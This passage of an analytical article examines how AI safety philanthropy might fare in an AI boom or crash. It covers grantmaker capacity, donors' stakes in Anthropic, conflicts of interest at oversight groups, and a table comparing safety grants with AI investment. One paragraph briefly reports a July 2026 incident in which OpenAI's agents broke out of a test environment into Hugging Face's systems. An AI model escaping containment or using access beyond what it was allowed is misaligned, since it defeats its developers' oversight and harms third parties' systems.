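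The most worrying outcome for safety would be for AI to keep advancing while attention faded. Politicians could decide that the danger had passed just as researchers were making the next advance. Critics of the idea that a crash would stop AI point out that cheap chips would let the remaining researchers try new designs. In the correction scenario, the world's computing power more than doubles by 2028, which supports their argument.

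After a crash, whether people who had warned about AI lost credibility would probably depend on what they had warned about. A prediction that AI would replace most office workers by 2028 would look wrong. But people who warned that AI agents might escape their developers' control could still cite the incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

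### More money than the field can place

In a boom, the field would be short of people who can spend the money well. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient, has estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Coefficient's technical safety team had three people investigating grants in late 2025 and awarded $157 million that year, or about $52 million per investigator. If all 30 to 60 evaluators worked at that pace, the field could award between $1.6 billion and $3.1 billion a year. The lower figure is close to what it will spend in 2026.

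New organisations take years to build. In 2019, Coefficient gave its first $250,000 to the programme that became MATS, which trains safety researchers. The programme began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains several groups a year of around 100 people each, and says more than 80% of its former fellows work in AI safety and security. MATS shows that the field can grow quickly from a small start, but a donor who wanted ten more such programmes in 2027 would have needed to begin in about 2020.

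Higher salaries could absorb part of any increase in safety funding. Coefficient is already considering raising pay because it competes with AI companies for staff. If a boom doubled the money for safety but raised the cost of each researcher by half, the field could employ only a third more people. A crash would have the opposite effect on salaries, since AI companies would pay less and lose some of their appeal.

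Technology executives' record also suggests that giving will be slow. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few of them have managed to give away most of their fortunes. Much of Anthropic employees' money may stay for years in donor-advised funds, which have no annual minimum for grants.

Even so, the potential gifts are enormous, and at Anthropic they grow faster than the share price. Canelakes reports that the board may add another 2% of the company to the Public Benefit Fund each time the company's value rises by 50%, which would first happen at a share price of about $124.50. A boom would therefore increase both the number of shares in the fund and the value of each.

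### Donors with a stake in the companies under scrutiny

Some of this money will fund oversight of the companies it comes from. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach for OpenAI. Redwood has a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. There is no sign that this affected the investigation, and Moskovitz had given up any personal profit from the stake. But the connection would make it easy for critics of the findings to question Redwood's independence.

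METR, which also took part, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Epoch AI accepts money from large developers. Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, which all work on AI risk, had published no policy on gifts from developers' employees. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. Anthropic's safety policy says that outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. Yet Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do those reviews.

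A donor can also influence the field by choosing what to fund. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation in order to serve Anthropic's interests. The accusation is hard to test, because a funder could also reject a campaign for a pause on its merits. But a donor whose wealth is in AI shares would lose money if the campaign succeeded, and may therefore find arguments against it more convincing.

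TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI now depends on the value of AI companies, so a crash would shrink the budget for it just as the need grew. This is partly right. Under the stress test's assumptions, about three fifths of the wealth behind current safety grants is in AI shares, and money from Anthropic's donors would raise that proportion.

Some donors deliberately keep AI shares as a hedge. If AI advances quickly, the shares rise and the donor has more money when the danger is greatest; if it stalls, the donor has less money, but there is also less danger to address. The hedge works when disappointing technology causes the crash, but fails when lenders panic or interest rates rise while the models keep improving, because the donor then loses money even though the danger hasn't fallen. A donor could keep some shares as a hedge and still sell enough to pay for several years of grants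 in advance.

### Safety spending compared with AI investment

Safety grants and AI investment can both fall while the ratio of grants to investment rises. The table compares grants with the capital expenditure of the large cloud companies. In one version of the boom, a tenth of Ransohoff's $37 billion a year, or $3.7 billion, goes to safety, while in the other, grantmakers can give out only $2 billion.

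| Case | Safety grants ($bn a year) | AI investment ($bn a year) | Safety grants per $1,000 of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.39 | 750 | $1.85 |
| Boom in 2028, new donors give freely | 5.09 | 1,320 | $3.86 |
| Boom in 2028, grantmakers are the limit | 2.00 | 1,320 | $1.52 |
| Plateau in 2028, grants unchanged | 1.39 | 750 | $1.85 |
| Correction in 2028, AI shares down 50% | 0.98 | 375 | $2.62 |
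| Correction in 2028, AI shares down 80%, others 30% | 0.57 | 375 | $1.51 |

If AI shares fall by 50%, safety grants drop by 29%, but investment halves, so safety funding rises relative to investment. If grantmakers' capacity limits spending in a boom, safety funding reaches a record but still falls relative to investment. The gap between the best and worst ratios of safety funding to investment is wider in the boom than in the correction, so what donors do with their new wealth could matter more than whether a crash comes.

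The ratio is crude because much of the investment pays for serving customers or for purposes other than AI, and the table leaves out developers' own safety work, which may be larger than all the grants combined. The ratio also doesn't capture the safety field's absolute size, which matters because testing a dangerous model takes roughly the same number of experts whether the industry spends $400 billion or $1 trillion.

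Suppose AI reaches a given level of ability at the end of 2028 in a boom and a year later in a correction. In the boom, safety grants of $2 billion a year would total $4 billion over 2027 and 2028. In the correction, grants over the three years from 2027 to 2029 would total about $2.9 billion if AI shares halve, and $1.7 billion in the deeper crash. The extra year of grants therefore does not make up for the lost money, but the extra time could still be worth more than the money if the field is short of experienced people, who take time to train.
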